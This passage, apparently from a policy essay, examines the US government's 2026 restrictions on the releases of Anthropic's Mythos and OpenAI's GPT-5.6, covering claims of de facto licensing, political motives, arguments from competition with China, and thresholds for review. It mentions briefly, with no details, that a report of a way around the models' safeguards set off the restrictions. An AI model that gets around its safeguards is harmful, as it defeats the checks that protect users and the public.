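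The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, about a way around the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous to release. The Brennan Center points out that the government acted before the testing process in the June order could have begun, and that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in designing that process.

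OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said that the government had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the government reportedly cleared the broad release. The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. It adds that experts across the political spectrum have described them the same way. The administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in early August but declined to make it public.

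These measures do not look like deregulation. Trump had revoked a requirement to report test results, calling it a danger to innovation, but an order that takes a product off the market is a much heavier restriction. OpenAI had to hold back its new model even though its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given 25 million dollars to Trump's main super PAC in 2025.

Some critics suspect that the June controls were meant to punish Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, but the administration has kept fighting the case. Transformer says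 it is hard to tell whether the controls came from concern about safety or from the administration's wish to crush a company it disliked. Allies of the administration deny that the controls had any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

The dates only modestly support the suspicion. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was limited for 12, which is not a large difference given that Anthropic was in open conflict with the government and OpenAI was on good terms with it. The treatment differed more than the timing. OpenAI got a request before its launch and could keep serving selected partners, while Anthropic got an order after its customers had begun to rely on the product. But Mythos came first, and officials without a working procedure might have improvised badly with any company. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts Trump's motives, accepts that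 the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

### China and the case for light rules

Supporters of light rules mostly appeal to competition with China. They argue that if American companies have to wait for permission, Chinese companies will catch up and sell their models to the rest of the world. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned after the GPT-5.6 decision that limits on releases could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

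A second argument, from the James Madison Institute, is that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it, however good the original intentions. The institute prefers a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would show CAISI any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, with no new law. The proposal is quite close to the June order as written. Its weakness is that a company could still release a model after testers found something serious.

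The argument from competition with China is sound within limits, but the administration has applied it unevenly. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Critics in both parties replied that advanced chips were what China's AI developers lacked most. If the need to outpace China justifies sparing American companies a safety rule, it seems to justify withholding the chips too. Both decisions make more sense as favours to American sellers than as parts of a consistent strategy against China.

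Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not campaigned for Trump, but he spent much of his time on stage at the company's conference in Washington in late 2025 praising him. Alpert (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, compares this choreographed deference with the way Chinese technology leaders treat Beijing. It also resembles the scene Gelin described in 2017, although Huang's company stood to gain from a specific decision, and Gelin did not identify one for any of the executives he wrote about.

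The 2026 framework also treats China oddly. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it exempts open models and relies on developers to cooperate, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to do. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. An American company that sells access to a closed model may therefore face a review, while anyone can download a Chinese model that has not been reviewed. The exemption also suits investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, whose start-ups often build on open models. These investors have perhaps gained more than any other group in the alliance from the 2026 changes, which mainly affect the two or three large developers that Andreessen had accused Biden of favouring.

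It is still unclear what brings a model under review. Biden's order used the amount of computation in training, which is easy to measure in advance. Tech Policy Press objects that developers can stay below such a threshold, that better algorithms make it less useful, and that further training can change what a model can do while using little computation. It recommends using a threshold only as a first screen, then testing for dangerous capabilities and considering how widely the developer will release the model. If the threshold is unpublished, outsiders also can't check whether officials apply it equally, regardless of whether they like the company.

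Many critics of the administration therefore want more legal limits on its discretion. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require disclosure and court review and let Congress overrule the decision. The James Madison Institute would see this as another choke point, and a future president could misuse it. But the government showed in June 2026 that it could already use export law to take a model off the market. A company in Anthropic's position would have been better off with published criteria and a quick hearing before a judge.
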